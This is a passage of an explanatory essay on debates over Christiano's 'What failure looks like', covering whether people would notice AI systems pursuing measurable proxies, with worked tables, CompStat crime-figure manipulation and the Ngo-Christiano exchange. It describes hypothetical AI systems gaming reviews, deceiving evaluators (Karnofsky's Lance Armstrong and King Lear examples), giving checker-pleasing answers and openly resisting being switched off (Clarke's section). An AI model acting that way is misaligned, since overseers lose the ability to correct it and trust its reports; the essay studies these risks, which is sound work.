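The first of these experiments is from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Critics pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranking may have been less harmful than usual. The 2023 experiment is from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), and the 2024 one is from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025).

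Russell was therefore right that ranking for engagement can favour posts that users don't want, and ranking can also influence what people think. But the measured effects are modest, and none of these experiments tested whether ranking makes people more predictable. The experiments also can't rule out effects that build up over many years or that arise because everyone else uses ranked feeds.

These results support both sides of the argument about detection. Critics noticed something wrong with social media years before most of these experiments. But a user could hardly notice a two-point change in her own feelings, and even researchers can easily miss an effect. Gauthier and colleagues think switching off the ranking changed so little partly because users kept following accounts it had introduced them to. Someone who tested the ranking only by switching it off would have concluded that it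 did nothing. People have also kept using ranked feeds despite the criticism, and Clarke's 2020 account discusses obstacles like this, which remain after a problem is detected.

### Random and systematic misses

Both sides of this dispute can accept that people will catch most bad tricks. They disagree about the ones that people miss.

Suppose that an AI system has 1,000 ways to raise a measure without doing the good that the measure stands for. Reviewers examine the system, catch 90% of the tricks and remove them, which leaves 100. They then review it twice more. The result depends on why they missed those 100:

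| Why reviewers missed the 100 | Left after first review | Left after second review | Left after third review | Found by second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by chance | 100 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| Half by chance, half because no reviewer could see them | 100 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| All because no reviewer could see them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Misses are random if, for example, reviewers are tired or look at only a sample of the system's actions. A trick that survives one review then has a 90% chance of being caught in the next, and if the system keeps using it, its chance of surviving five reviews is only one in 100,000. Even if optimization finds the last remaining trick, reviewers will probably catch it before long.

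Reviewers will miss a trick systematically if something about it prevents them from seeing it, for example if they rely on complaints and the trick leaves its victims content. A hundred reviews of the same kind would all miss it. The system doesn't have to look for tricks that people can't see, because reviewers have removed all the others. If it keeps searching for ways to raise the measure, it will settle on some of the tricks that remain, and the measure will be high while the reviews find nothing.

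The first review gives the same result in all three cases, so a 90% success rate doesn't show which case holds. If the second review finds 90 new tricks, the earlier misses were mostly random. But if it finds none, the reviewers can't tell whether any tricks remain, because they don't know that the system started with 1,000.

Hobson's argument holds to some extent even when all the misses are systematic. If the system tries its tricks in random order, people will see about nine on average before it reaches the first one they can't see. Nine public scandals might well persuade a city to scrap the system. But if a company's own reviewers remove those nine before release, the public won't hear about them and may trust the system more than it should.

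The best reply to the problem of systematic misses is to use different methods of review, because with enough variety these misses behave much like random ones. Suppose two teams each overlook 10% of the 1,000 tricks, for unrelated reasons. Together they overlook only 10, and a third such team would reduce this to one. People in a city learn about crime from police reports, insurance claims, newspapers, hospital records and neighbours, and a trick that hides a crime from one of these sources may be obvious from another.

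This stops working if the teams share a blind spot. They may all get their information from the same AI system, or the problem may be too complicated for any of them to understand, as Christiano imagined when he said the videos would still look fine. So the objection that people would notice holds if misses are mostly random, or if people can find reviewers with different blind spots. Researchers have since run relevant experiments on human evaluators.

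### Wentworth's case against relying on testing and repair

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that important failures to notice problems would be systematic. He describes most engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks people will probably survive if this loop works for AI, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should concentrate on situations in which it fails. He quotes Part I at length as an example of such a situation.

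His simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently instead. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the customers' problems remain and probably get worse, because the developers no longer learn about them.

Wentworth thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. The method fixes some real problems, but it also favours errors that people systematically overlook, and he stressed that this happens even when the system isn't very capable. Christiano argued that repairs fail because of growing complexity, whereas Wentworth argued that the repairs can make the remaining problems harder to see.

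A defender of the detection objection can say that the executive should listen to customers as well as watch the dashboard, since customers still see the program fail. Wentworth admitted that humanity has survived even though large organizations hide problems all the time. He thought this was because disasters eventually expose some of these problems, and because people with only 20th-century abilities found it hard to wipe out their own species.

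One commenter thought he had overlooked that badly run organizations usually fail before they do much damage to outsiders. Companies lose customers, governments lose elections, and people leave unsafe cities, as many left Detroit. Those who leave then join better-run organizations. This objection is strong where people can compare real results. It is weaker in the Part I scenario, because competition also rewards companies that are good at manipulating their customers, and residents can't escape to a better city if every city uses similar AI systems.

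Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth had treated testing and repair as either working or failing. Ngo argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still make the difference between disaster and survival. Wentworth replied that companies will train away the problems customers notice without any help from safety researchers, and that further research on human feedback would matter only in a narrow range of cases in between. Ngo didn't think those cases were rare. He also found it odd that Wentworth supported his near-certainty of failure by quoting Christiano, who considered the effect far less important.

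Ngo's position resembles the middle row of the table. If reviewers can remove 950 of the 1,000 tricks and the other 50 do little harm, the repairs were well worth making. Wentworth would need to show that the remaining 50 include something terrible. The table can't be used to decide this because it includes only the number of tricks, not how harmful they are.

### Problems that people don't know to look for

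Wentworth also described failures in which nobody hides anything. In one example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, and nothing in its tests prompts the owner to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb, so the owner publishes the plans without ever asking.

A commenter suggested asking the AI a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans is a good idea. Wentworth replied that several problems would remain, including whether people could verify the AI's answer. He gave the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by a process that looks like witchcraft. If one AI adviser says that the powder will explode and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even after hearing them argue. He could follow the recipe himself,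 but he would be mixing explosives on the advice of an AI he has no reason to trust.

Experimenting with a very small amount, the defender's natural answer, would work for gunpowder but not for harms that appear only on a large scale or after a long time. Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test of an engine would have shown that it damaged people's minds. The damage became apparent only after decades of use by a large population. He added that lead made people more stupid and aggressive, so the harm can also weaken people's ability to deal with it.

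A commenter objected that the inventors of leaded gasoline knew it was harmful and sold it anyway for profit. To that extent, the case is an example of people ignoring or concealing a danger rather than failing to see it. Countries eventually banned leaded gasoline, which suggests that people can recognize even a slow and widespread harm if they have enough time and can still reverse the decision.

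Another commenter was mainly concerned about time, since testing and repair might eventually succeed but take more attempts than people get before an irreversible catastrophe. Even the random misses in the table took three reviews to fall from 1,000 to one. If each review takes ten years and people lose control after fifteen, they will complete only one review, and 100 tricks will remain. The problem also changes while people work on it, because newer AI systems may use tricks that older ones couldn't.

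These are reasons to doubt testing and repair, but relying on untested reasoning may be worse. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to this kind of argument, points out that errors creep into any long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against experience, and that people have a poor record of getting things right this way. If so, the sensible course is to make more problems visible enough to test. Wentworth largely agreed, telling a commenter that this was one of the main ways to attack the hard problems and the reason research into the inner workings of AI systems is so valuable.

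The disagreement has continued. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that accepts it fully. Its author took the possibility seriously but thought trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

### Karnofsky on why safety is hard to measure

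Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, raised a similar worry by comparing AI with cars. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) describes how engineers crash test cars and drive new models on quiet roads before they go on sale. If a fault gets through, it usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. The detection objection assumes that AI faults will also be caught in testing or corrected after limited harm. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a successful AI test might be misleading.

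He named one after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while seeming unusually free of doping. If developers catch an AI system deceiving people, change its training and then find fewer deceptions, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. The developers can't tell which from the number of deceptions they find.

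Karnofsky was mostly concerned with AI systems that have aims of their own, which is closer to Part II. But his example also applies to Part I, because the number of problems that reviewers find is a measurable proxy. A company that trains its systems to reduce this number may lower it without fixing the underlying problems, even if no system intends to mislead the company.

Armstrong's case is partly encouraging, because investigators did expose him, though more than five years after his last win, and former teammates testified against him. Karnofsky also thought a system that behaves well whenever people might catch it misbehaving could be useful, provided they can audit it often enough in real use. He hoped researchers would learn to detect deception by examining a system's internal workings, so they wouldn't have to rely only on its behavior.

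He also draws a comparison with King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt once he has no power over them. People can test AI systems only while people are still in charge, and a system may behave differently once they aren't. In Part I, the same problem applies to correcting mistakes. If a city can easily correct an AI system's mistakes today, that is weak evidence that it could still do so after every rival system, supplier and government office depends on that system. A defender can recommend handing over power in small steps and keeping the old arrangement available at each step. This should reveal problems that grow gradually, but not those that appear only when people can no longer go back.

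Karnofsky also compared safety research in 2022 to testing medicines on mice, because AI systems then weren't capable enough to show the deception and manipulation that worried him. He expected this difficulty to be temporary, and it has become less serious now that current systems show failures like those Redwood Research described. These failures give the defender more to learn from, but they also make "absence of evidence" a weaker argument than it was in 2019.

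A defender can do least about Karnofsky's last difficulty, which he called the "first contact" problem. He thought future AI systems might be so much more capable than people that planning for them would be like planning to meet extraterrestrials. The systems might reason with concepts that people couldn't understand even after centuries of effort. People could still judge some of the effects of what the systems did, but not harmful effects that were also beyond their understanding.

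He ends with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can interview applicants and give them trial work, but can't check their references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and others want to steal the company. Those who want to please the child are the most like the AI systems in Part I. Such a person could run the company badly for years while the child stayed happy, without leaving the obvious shortfall in the accounts that a thief might.

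In Hanson's version, a rich child probably gains from more capable advisers. Cotra's child might gain too, but has no good way to tell. The child could hire several adults and reward them for exposing one another's mistakes. This would help most when the adults can point to something an eight-year-old can check, such as an empty bank account.

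## Why noticing might not be enough: Sam Clarke's account of 2020

Dantzig could ignore his computer's diet as soon as he saw that it was absurd. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke asked what happens if some people see the problem but society still can't stop. AI systems don't kill everyone in Part I, so he thought the story describes a permanent disaster only if the world gets stuck in a bad state. He found Christiano unclear about why it would.

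Clarke spent about 70 hours on the question and proposed five mechanisms. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity lead people to rely more and more on badly aimed AI, even though at least some of them can tell it will end badly. Dependency and opposition then turn a delay into lock-in, a state that people can't reverse even if they want to.

### Incentives and lobbying

Clarke's example of short-term incentives is a US police department that uses an algorithm to predict crime. The algorithm is biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to make it pursue fairness, which is hard to measure. But the department has crime targets and a limited budget, and the algorithm costs less than hiring staff to think about bias. A chief who sees the problem can't easily act on it, because doing so would probably increase reported crime and damage the chief's career. Companies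 and governments are in the same position if those that hold back from using AI fall behind those that don't.

This mechanism can work even when everyone involved knows they would be better off if they all held back, because each does better by going ahead. The AI researcher David Krueger has said that foreseeing such risks is "predictably insufficient" to stop them, because they result from social dilemmas.

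Shah wasn't sure about the police example. A biased algorithm might lead to less crime at a lower cost than human decisions, which are also biased, and he doubted that people would clearly prefer the human decisions after careful thought. Clarke agreed, but said people should also consider whether the algorithm would become entrenched or set a precedent. Even if a police chief's choice is right for the city this year, it could make later mistakes harder to undo.

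Regulatory capture is when people who profit from an AI system use their money and connections to weaken the rules on it. Clarke says Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when it already knew about the problems with user data and misinformation around the 2016 election. Such lobbyists understand the situation well. Public ignorance helps them, but they can also win against a well-informed public, because a few companies with a lot to lose will often try harder than millions of people who each lose a little.

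### When every figure looks good

Genuine ambiguity does depend on ignorance, but people only have to be unsure whether things are going well, not wrong about it. Reported security, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP will all look excellent, and Clarke points out that people who doubt that all is well may have only a vague sense of loss as contrary evidence.

A vague sense that life is getting worse can be better evidence than official figures. Suppose that life is getting worse in half of a country's towns. In the past, official figures rose in 90% of the improving towns and 20% of the worsening ones, so a resident who saw them rise could estimate an 18% chance that her town was getting worse. Now AI systems push the figures up in 99% of the improving towns and 95% of the worsening ones, so seeing them rise should only lower her estimate from 50% to 49%. If 60% of people in worsening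 towns feel uneasy, compared with 40% in improving ones, her own unease should then raise her estimate to 59%.

She would still have trouble convincing the council. The figures were good evidence for years, and to show that they no longer are, she would need another way to find out which towns had got worse. If the council keeps interpreting the figures as it always has, it will conclude that her town is probably fine.

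Ambiguity also makes the incentive problem harder to solve, since governments are unlikely to make sacrifices together if they disagree about how serious a danger is. Clarke thought AI could make this worse by spreading misinformation. Even if nobody believed it, the misinformation could distract the people who were trying to work out what was wrong.

Fast change is easier to notice than slow change but leaves less time to respond, and Clarke was very unsure which effect would matter more. He leaned towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed. He suggested that researchers publish descriptions of the early warning signs in advance. This should reduce the ambiguity somewhat, because a predicted problem is harder to explain away.

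### Dependency and opposition

Clarke explains dependency by imagining a study that finds that using electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. He expects people would look for ways to modify the grid and some would try to discredit the study, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. Giving it up would destabilize society and make war more likely, so keeping it might even be reasonable.

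People also lose the skills they would need to go back. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, countries will probably save money by closing medical and law schools. Suppose a country trains no new doctors and 4% of the remaining ones stop practising each year. Two thirds are left after ten years, and about a third after 25. The country can reopen its medical schools, but by then it has few people to teach in them.

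Dependency doesn't require ignorance at the start. People can know exactly what is wrong and be unable to bear the consequences of fixing it, then become ignorant as they lose skills. However, depending on AI is different from depending on *badly aimed* AI. A country that can't manage without its AI doctors may still be able to change what it rewards them for. Dependency locks in the failure only if people can't work out a better measure, which is the understanding step again, or if something stops them from adopting it.

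Opposition from AI systems could stop people from fixing the problem, and Clarke describes two forms it could take. The systems may hide the problem by manipulating what people see and value, which works only if people don't know what is happening. Or they may resist openly, because being switched off would lower their scores, and this could work even if everyone understood what was happening.

Clarke thought people's prospects were better with narrow AI systems than with more general ones. If a police system only tries to minimize complaints by the end of the day, it has no reason to run a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless, though it might still offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders, or cut the funding for research on AI that pursues goals that are hard to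 measure. Vanessa Kosoy replied that companies and governments have strong reasons to build general systems, since long-term planning brings them money and power. She argued that each would gain for a while, but that together they would destroy everything people value.

Shah wrote that he expects lock-in because of dependency and opposition, and that the other three mechanisms matter less. If he is right, the detection objection is weaker, because knowing about a problem does little by itself to remove dependency or overcome open resistance. But including opposition also changes the story, because Christiano's whimper was supposed to be possible without any AI system wanting power, and a system that openly fights to keep its position is hard to distinguish from one that wants power.

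### What happened to New York's crime figures

Clarke's example of CompStat, a police management system, is a good test of whether noticing is enough. He took his account from a podcast, but there is also survey research on the same events.

New York's police introduced CompStat in 1994. According to Reply All's *The Crime Machine, Part I* (2018), commanders had to explain to their superiors what they were doing about crime in their precincts, with the data on a giant screen. Those who couldn't answer were humiliated and then fired. Felonies had fallen by 39% by the end of 1995. But the commanders were also in charge of counting the crimes. Some who couldn't reduce crime turned victims away, changed the written account of what had happened, or threw the paperwork out, according to the podcast as quoted in FlowingData's *The Crime Machine* (2018).

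Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, surveyed retired New York officers by email in 2012. They wrote to 4,069 people, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 of them. They asked whether the officers personally knew of crime reports that someone had changed to make the figures look better, and how much pressure of various kinds precinct staff had felt, on a scale from 1 to 10:

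| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to reduce serious crime | Pressure to downgrade serious crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

One officer described how a robbery was recorded as a separate theft and assault, which are both misdemeanours. Another said that thefts were recorded as "lost property".

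Part of the jump between the last two rows may come from the survey's design. Eterno and colleagues told everyone who retired in 1994 or later to answer only about the years since 1994, so someone who retired in 1996 had about two years of CompStat to report on, while someone who retired in 2012 had about 18. The rise from 30% to 56% is more convincing because the officers in the first row could draw on their whole careers, although those officers had to remember events from at least 18 years earlier. The question also allowed second-hand knowledge.

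The survey can't show how many reports the police altered, so it doesn't confirm Clarke's figure of a 40% actual fall in crime when the reported fall was 80%. He says the 80% fall took "one year", but it is the total fall since 1990, which the department put at 79.67%. In the survey, 58.2% of the retired officers said they weren't confident that major crime had fallen that far.

A writer for City Journal accused Eterno and Silverman of presenting the whole decline in crime as a mirage, and the decline was clearly real. The criminologist Franklin Zimring, in Scientific American's *The City That Became Safe*, accepts that police reporting has problems but considers the official story true. Murder is much harder to hide than theft, and according to Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*, New York's murder rate ranked in the middle among the five largest US cities in 1990 and was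 the lowest in 2009.

Assault figures are easier to manipulate than murder figures, since an officer decides how serious an assault was. Eterno and colleagues cite city health data in which emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults. Hospitals may have become better at recording the causes of injuries, so this doesn't prove that the police hid the difference. But the department could well have had accurate murder figures and badly misleading assault figures.

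Clarke thought it plausible that pressure to meet the targets left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. This is hard to believe of New York in the 1990s, when crime fell, though it was also falling across the country and researchers disagree about how much the police contributed. The claim is more plausible for later years. The table suggests that when the department introduced CompStat, it put more pressure on officers to reduce crime and to report it accurately. The pressure for accuracy then fell back, while the pressure for lower figures kept growing.

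Many people knew about this. Two police unions said publicly in 2004 that reports were being downgraded and that this was widely known in the department. In 2005 the head of a city anti-corruption commission resigned after the police refused to show him their crime reports and the mayor declined to overrule them. This American Life's *Is That a Tape Recorder in Your Pocket* recounts how an officer, Adrian Schoolcraft, recorded his colleagues and supervisors for 17 months and captured orders to downgrade crimes. In 2011 the department appointed three former prosecutors to examine its auditing, and they reported in 2013.

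So the practice survived for years among people who understood it, mostly because of the incentives Clarke describes. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 crimes a year, and its commander records 800 and is then promoted. If his successor records all 1,000, crime appears to have risen by 25% in her first year, and she has to explain this at the next meeting. She could expose her predecessor, who now outranks her, or leave 200 crimes unrecorded as he did.

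But the case doesn't show lock-in. Unions, journalists and researchers could all discuss the problem openly, and the city always had the power to let outsiders count the crimes. The case supports the mechanisms that cause delay, but it provides little evidence about the ones that are supposed to make a failure permanent.

### New Zealand and other precedents

Clarke looked to history for cases where his mechanisms had worked together. In the case of climate change, incentives, lobbying and ambiguity have delayed a response, but the damage is irreversible for physical reasons. Farming may have left the average person less healthy than foraging did, but farmers were more numerous and displaced the foragers. After some generations, they had too many people to feed and too few foraging skills to go back.

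Clarke considered the colonization of New Zealand a fairly close match for Part I. In his telling, the Māori were the only people there in 1769, and they gained at first from trade with the British. Selling land for guns made a tribe safer, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But together the tribes were giving up their country very cheaply. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of it for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Clarke writes that Māori values have since been one influence among many on New Zealand's future, and not a strong one. His wording deliberately echoes the end of Part I.

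Shah thought the comparison fitted surprisingly well. It shows how people could lose their influence through a series of trades that each made sense, and how hard the loss was to reverse even after everyone could see it. It fits the beginning of Part I much less well. The Māori didn't create the British or choose their goals, whereas people will build the AI systems, decide what to reward and have many chances to change it. The British also wanted land from early on and had an empire behind them, so they are more like the influence-seeking systems of Part II than a proxy that slowly goes wrong.

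Clarke called this kind of evidence far from decisive. He had picked cases where people got stuck, and he suggested looking for cases where the same mechanisms were present but people got free. Until someone does that, the precedents show that lock-in can happen but not how often it happens.

### Asking the machines what they did

The truth about New York's figures came out because officers revealed it in a survey. They were anonymous and already retired, so the department could do little to punish them. A police force made up of AI systems would have no retired officers to ask. This is a practical side of Clarke, Shah and Ofer's disagreement about whether AI systems are harder to inspect than the people they replace.

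Much of Shah's confidence came from his view of the timing. He expected AI systems to replace individual people, not whole institutions, while people could still prevent the failure. Once AI systems had replaced whole institutions, he thought, it would probably be far too late to do anything. Clarke agreed that Part I seemed closer to AI replacing individuals, but was confused about what that would look like, because an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. Shah thought companies would more likely use copies of specialized systems, each equivalent to a graduate in some subject.

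Ofer worried about how the systems would interact. One system might advise a chief executive and another the regulator, and they could influence each other in ways nobody recognized as communication. Shah, who expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, thought this unlikely. Ofer answered that systems trained to behave in humanlike ways would have to compete with others that developers had optimized for profit or for the time users spend on a site.

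An investigator could give an AI system a thousand versions of a robbery report and see which ones it downgrades, a test nobody could run on a police officer. But the investigator would need access to the system, and New York's police wouldn't even let a city commission read their paperwork. How easily outsiders can inspect an institution depends on who controls access as well as on how the institution works.

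### How bad the ending would be

If the world does get stuck, it still isn't clear what it gets stuck in. Clarke gives four possibilities:

| What the world is like | Compared with today |
|---|---|
| AI systems become vastly more powerful than people, who slowly die out as insect species do now | Much worse |
| Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds | Worse |
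| People keep some influence, but their values are one force among many and they can use only 1% of the resources within humanity's reach in space | Better |
| People lead fairly good lives, because they corrected the proxies along the way until these captured much of what they value, though they still can't use all of those resources | Much better |

Clarke thought Christiano had the 1% world in mind, but couldn't see why it should be the most likely. In the world with the corrected proxies, the detection objection is mostly right, since people kept noticing and fixing problems for long enough to matter.

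Shah's picture, in which everyone alive has a great life but people don't steer the future, belongs with the two better worlds. Whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one cares about what humanity could have become. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might happily accept it.

To find out how harmful proxies tend to be, Clarke proposed comparing cases like CompStat with milder ones, such as the pressure on academics to publish. That pressure does some damage, but plenty of important research still gets done. He added that common sense and checks and balances limit the harm in human institutions, and that AI systems pursuing measurable goals may have neither.

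Donald Hobson had argued in 2019 that people would catch simple AI systems misbehaving, but he expected far worse from very capable ones. He thought almost any easily measured goal would lead to a world with no place for people as they are now if a system pursued it hard enough. For an AI system that enforces the law, there is no sharp line between educating people, reducing lead pollution, and using advanced technology to rewire their brains so that they always obey. He argued that people exist only in a very specific kind of world, and that once AI systems are powerful enough, that world will continue only if one of them is trying to preserve it. He allowed that decades might pass first, with people still around while things went wrong in the way Clarke describes, and Shah's contented people could be living in those decades.

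## Whether capable AI would still favour what is easy to measure, 2021

Hobson assumed that even a very capable AI system would pursue something easy to measure. Tobias Baumann had questioned this in the same 2019 thread. He thought that if machine learning struggles with hard-to-measure goals, this is a limitation of current methods, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue those goals too.

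Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to be better at pursuing measurable goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and repeat what works. But he added that there is "some real sense" in which overcoming the bias towards measurable goals requires solving alignment. A system may understand perfectly well what makes a neighbourhood safe and still aim only to keep complaints low, because developers rewarded it for that. More intelligence would make it better able to pursue safety but wouldn't change its aim.

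Christiano's reply is partly true by definition. Part I describes what happens if intent alignment remains unsolved, so it excludes a system that really tries to make the neighbourhood safe. That leaves open how likely developers are to get such a system from the training they can do.

John Maxwell suggested using trial and error on the measurements themselves, trying many to find out which generalizes best. This could remove errors peculiar to one measure. But to judge which generalizes best, someone has to know what the good result was in at least some cases, which is the hard part for the goals in Part I.

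### Ngo's case against a slow catastrophe

Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* treats Part I as a story about competition, in which companies and states hand power to narrow systems, each trained on some metric, because they would fall behind if they refused. Ngo called the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and considered the story an exceptional claim that rested on half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up.

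Ngo began by expecting that a new technology will usually do more good than harm, as Google's search engine does even though Google mostly optimizes it for things it can measure. He also expected that people will usually stop uses that turn out to be bad for humanity. He admitted that this second pattern is less reliable, but thought an unprecedented catastrophe should also produce unprecedented support for stopping it.

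He also doubted that the pressure towards measurable goals is strong. Politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, and Ngo wrote that he would be very happy if voters started scrutinizing laws at all. The biggest technology companies have cash to spare. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks. Most companies compete by innovating, which is hard to measure. Optimizing a metric as far as possible would matter more in a stagnant economy than in one that AI is transforming.

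Ngo went too far when he called most key institutions "near-invulnerable" to over-optimization. New York's police commanders could lose their jobs over their crime figures, and some changed the figures. Institutions also resist targets partly because the people in them are slow, stubborn or attached to other goals, and AI systems that replaced those people might not share those traits. But his point about slack is a good reason to doubt that competition alone would force companies into extortion and theft.

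Ngo thought the United States didn't seem very worried about falling behind China. He also thought a military race would depend on a few decisive technologies, which a country could develop without changing its whole society. Christiano replied that US policymakers, especially in defence, are quite concerned about falling behind China. Christiano disagreed with Ngo about competition generally, but didn't think his own argument depended on it.

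Ngo also thought an automated economy might be easier to understand than today's, since planners could track many more quantities and analyse them with machine learning. Christiano's talk on AI takeover gives a reason to doubt this. People now often have to understand a task quite well before they can put an AI system to work on it, but AI may take over that job too.

### Narrow systems and general ones

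Ngo's most serious objection was that an AI system flexible enough to be dangerous should also be able to learn behaviour subtle enough to be good. Extortion is profitable only if the extortionist isn't arrested a few months later, and he couldn't see how anyone would train a narrow system on that. A police system that kept surveys from revealing its failures would have to anticipate researchers and outmanoeuvre them. That would take roughly human-level reasoning, and humans can follow vague instructions and learn new tasks from very few examples. If the system instead learned the wrong goals early and then deceived people, he thought, that would be the familiar worry about misaligned AI and not a separate one.

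Christiano replied that he hadn't meant narrow systems, and that the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to reach their goals. Ngo then added a note to his essay that his reading didn't seem to be the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed that section.

They also disagreed about what counts as steering the future. Ngo gave the example of Facebook's news feed, which he thought pushes society towards political polarization without being an agent. Christiano said it does so in roughly the way a toaster steers the world towards more toast. The feed doesn't choose posts in order to polarize people years later, so Christiano saw no reason for its influence on the future to grow as the technology improved. If he is right, social media is a weaker precedent for Part I than many people have assumed.

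Ngo compared the story to a warning, a few centuries ago, that machines would outcompete human muscle. They did, and people were better off. Christiano answered that he didn't see how physical power could serve some long-term goals and not others, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others. This is a good reply only if systems that understand what people want are still biased towards measurable goals, and Ngo had already asked whether they would be.

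### Two goals with the same training record

Developers can reward a system only on tasks where somebody can judge the result. On other tasks, the system has to generalize from what it learned, and it might pursue either the goal its developers intended or the goal of looking good to whoever checks its work.

For example, a city trains an AI system to advise its engineers. The developers ask it 10,000 questions with known answers, such as how much weight a beam held in a test, and reward each answer that the checkers accept. One possible system learns to give the true answer. Another learns to give whatever answer the checkers will accept. The city then asks 1,000 questions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a cheaper water pipe will last forty years. The checkers accept answers that match their own beliefs, which are wrong in 300 cases. If both systems know the truth and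 can also predict what the checkers believe, this happens:

| | System that gives the true answer | System that gives the acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, where the checkers are always right | 10,000 accepted, 10,000 correct | 10,000 accepted, 10,000 correct |
| Use, where the checkers are wrong about 300 questions | 700 accepted, 1,000 correct | 1,000 accepted, 700 correct |

The two systems look the same in the training record, and the ratings in use favour the wrong one. Training can also favour the wrong one if the checkers make occasional mistakes. If they had been wrong about 100 of the 10,000 training questions, the truthful system would have scored 9,900 and the other 10,000.

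Christiano thought a very natural version of "follow instructions" is "do things that the instruction-giver would rate highly", and that a system that ignored what its training rewarded would probably score worse. Ngo expected a system to learn to do what people say before it learned to seek high ratings. A system in training is given its instructions but may never observe its reward, much as people evolved many desires without evolving the concept of reproductive fitness. It would also be bad at fooling people for most of its training, and Ngo hoped that by the time it could fool them, it would already care about doing what they say.

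Christiano wasn't convinced, because he thought models in 2021 were already responding to quirks in how people rated them. Neither side had much evidence about which goal a system would learn first, or whether it would keep that goal once the other led to higher reward.

### Longer tasks and later checks

Ngo doubted that a system would carry a goal like reducing reported crime over to longer tasks, because reducing it over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. He thought a general habit of following instructions, learned across many different tasks, was far more likely to carry over. Such a habit has no strong bias towards what is easy to measure.

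Christiano listed several ways in which a system trained on 100-day tasks might handle 10,000-day tasks. It could repeat its short-term predictions many times. It could group weeks into months and months into years, as it had already learned to group days into weeks. Or it could collect money and other flexible forms of influence now and decide later how to use them. All of these could leave the system pursuing an extended version of its original goal. If that goal was a measurement, the failures described in Part I would result.

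Ngo then distinguished the checks that are quick enough to use in training from the slower ones that people can use to judge a system already in use. Two years after the city lays its pipes, for example, engineers could dig some of them up. If they discovered 150 of the 300 mistakes, the city would learn that its adviser wasn't reliable. A system that had learned only to satisfy the original checkers couldn't prevent this, because its training hadn't included digging. Ngo expected the slower checks to be very thorough, with thousands of people in whole academic disciplines studying what the most powerful systems do.

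Christiano expected developers to train for the slower checks too, since they use these checks to decide whether a system works. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans, and that a small amount of such data might be enough. In the city, a system that aimed to pass the two-year inspection would correct the 150 mistakes that engineers could find and keep the other 150. It would give 850 correct answers instead of 700, but it would get a perfect score on every check the city had.

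He argued that quick and slow checks are basically the same kind of thing and differ in how long they take. Training on tasks that take from one second to one month already spans about six powers of ten, and going from a month to two years adds only one more. What people really want is a different kind of thing, and nobody can define it cleanly. So he saw more reason to expect a system to generalize from quick checks to slow ones than from either to what people want.

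Ngo answered that selecting systems by their results over a year is far too slow to shape them much, and that most progress comes from deliberate design and from experiments that take days or weeks. He thought a system that did well on slow checks nobody had trained it for was probably either following instructions or deceiving people on purpose.

His argument is strong as long as developers keep the slow checks out of training. But a company whose customers report that last year's system gave bad advice will want to train the next one on those complaints. Doing so fixes the mistakes that customers found, but it also removes the evidence that would have exposed a system with the wrong goal.

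By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the story than when he wrote his essay. He still thought too much of it depended on an unexplained idea of which generalizations are "natural", and Christiano agreed. Christiano put the chance of a good generalization, if people really try, at no less than 25% or 50% and no more than 50% or 75%, so he didn't think capable AI would inevitably pursue what is easy to measure. He worried more that people couldn't test which training methods work, since a system with a bad goal would also look good over long periods.

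### Whether Part I can do without power-seeking

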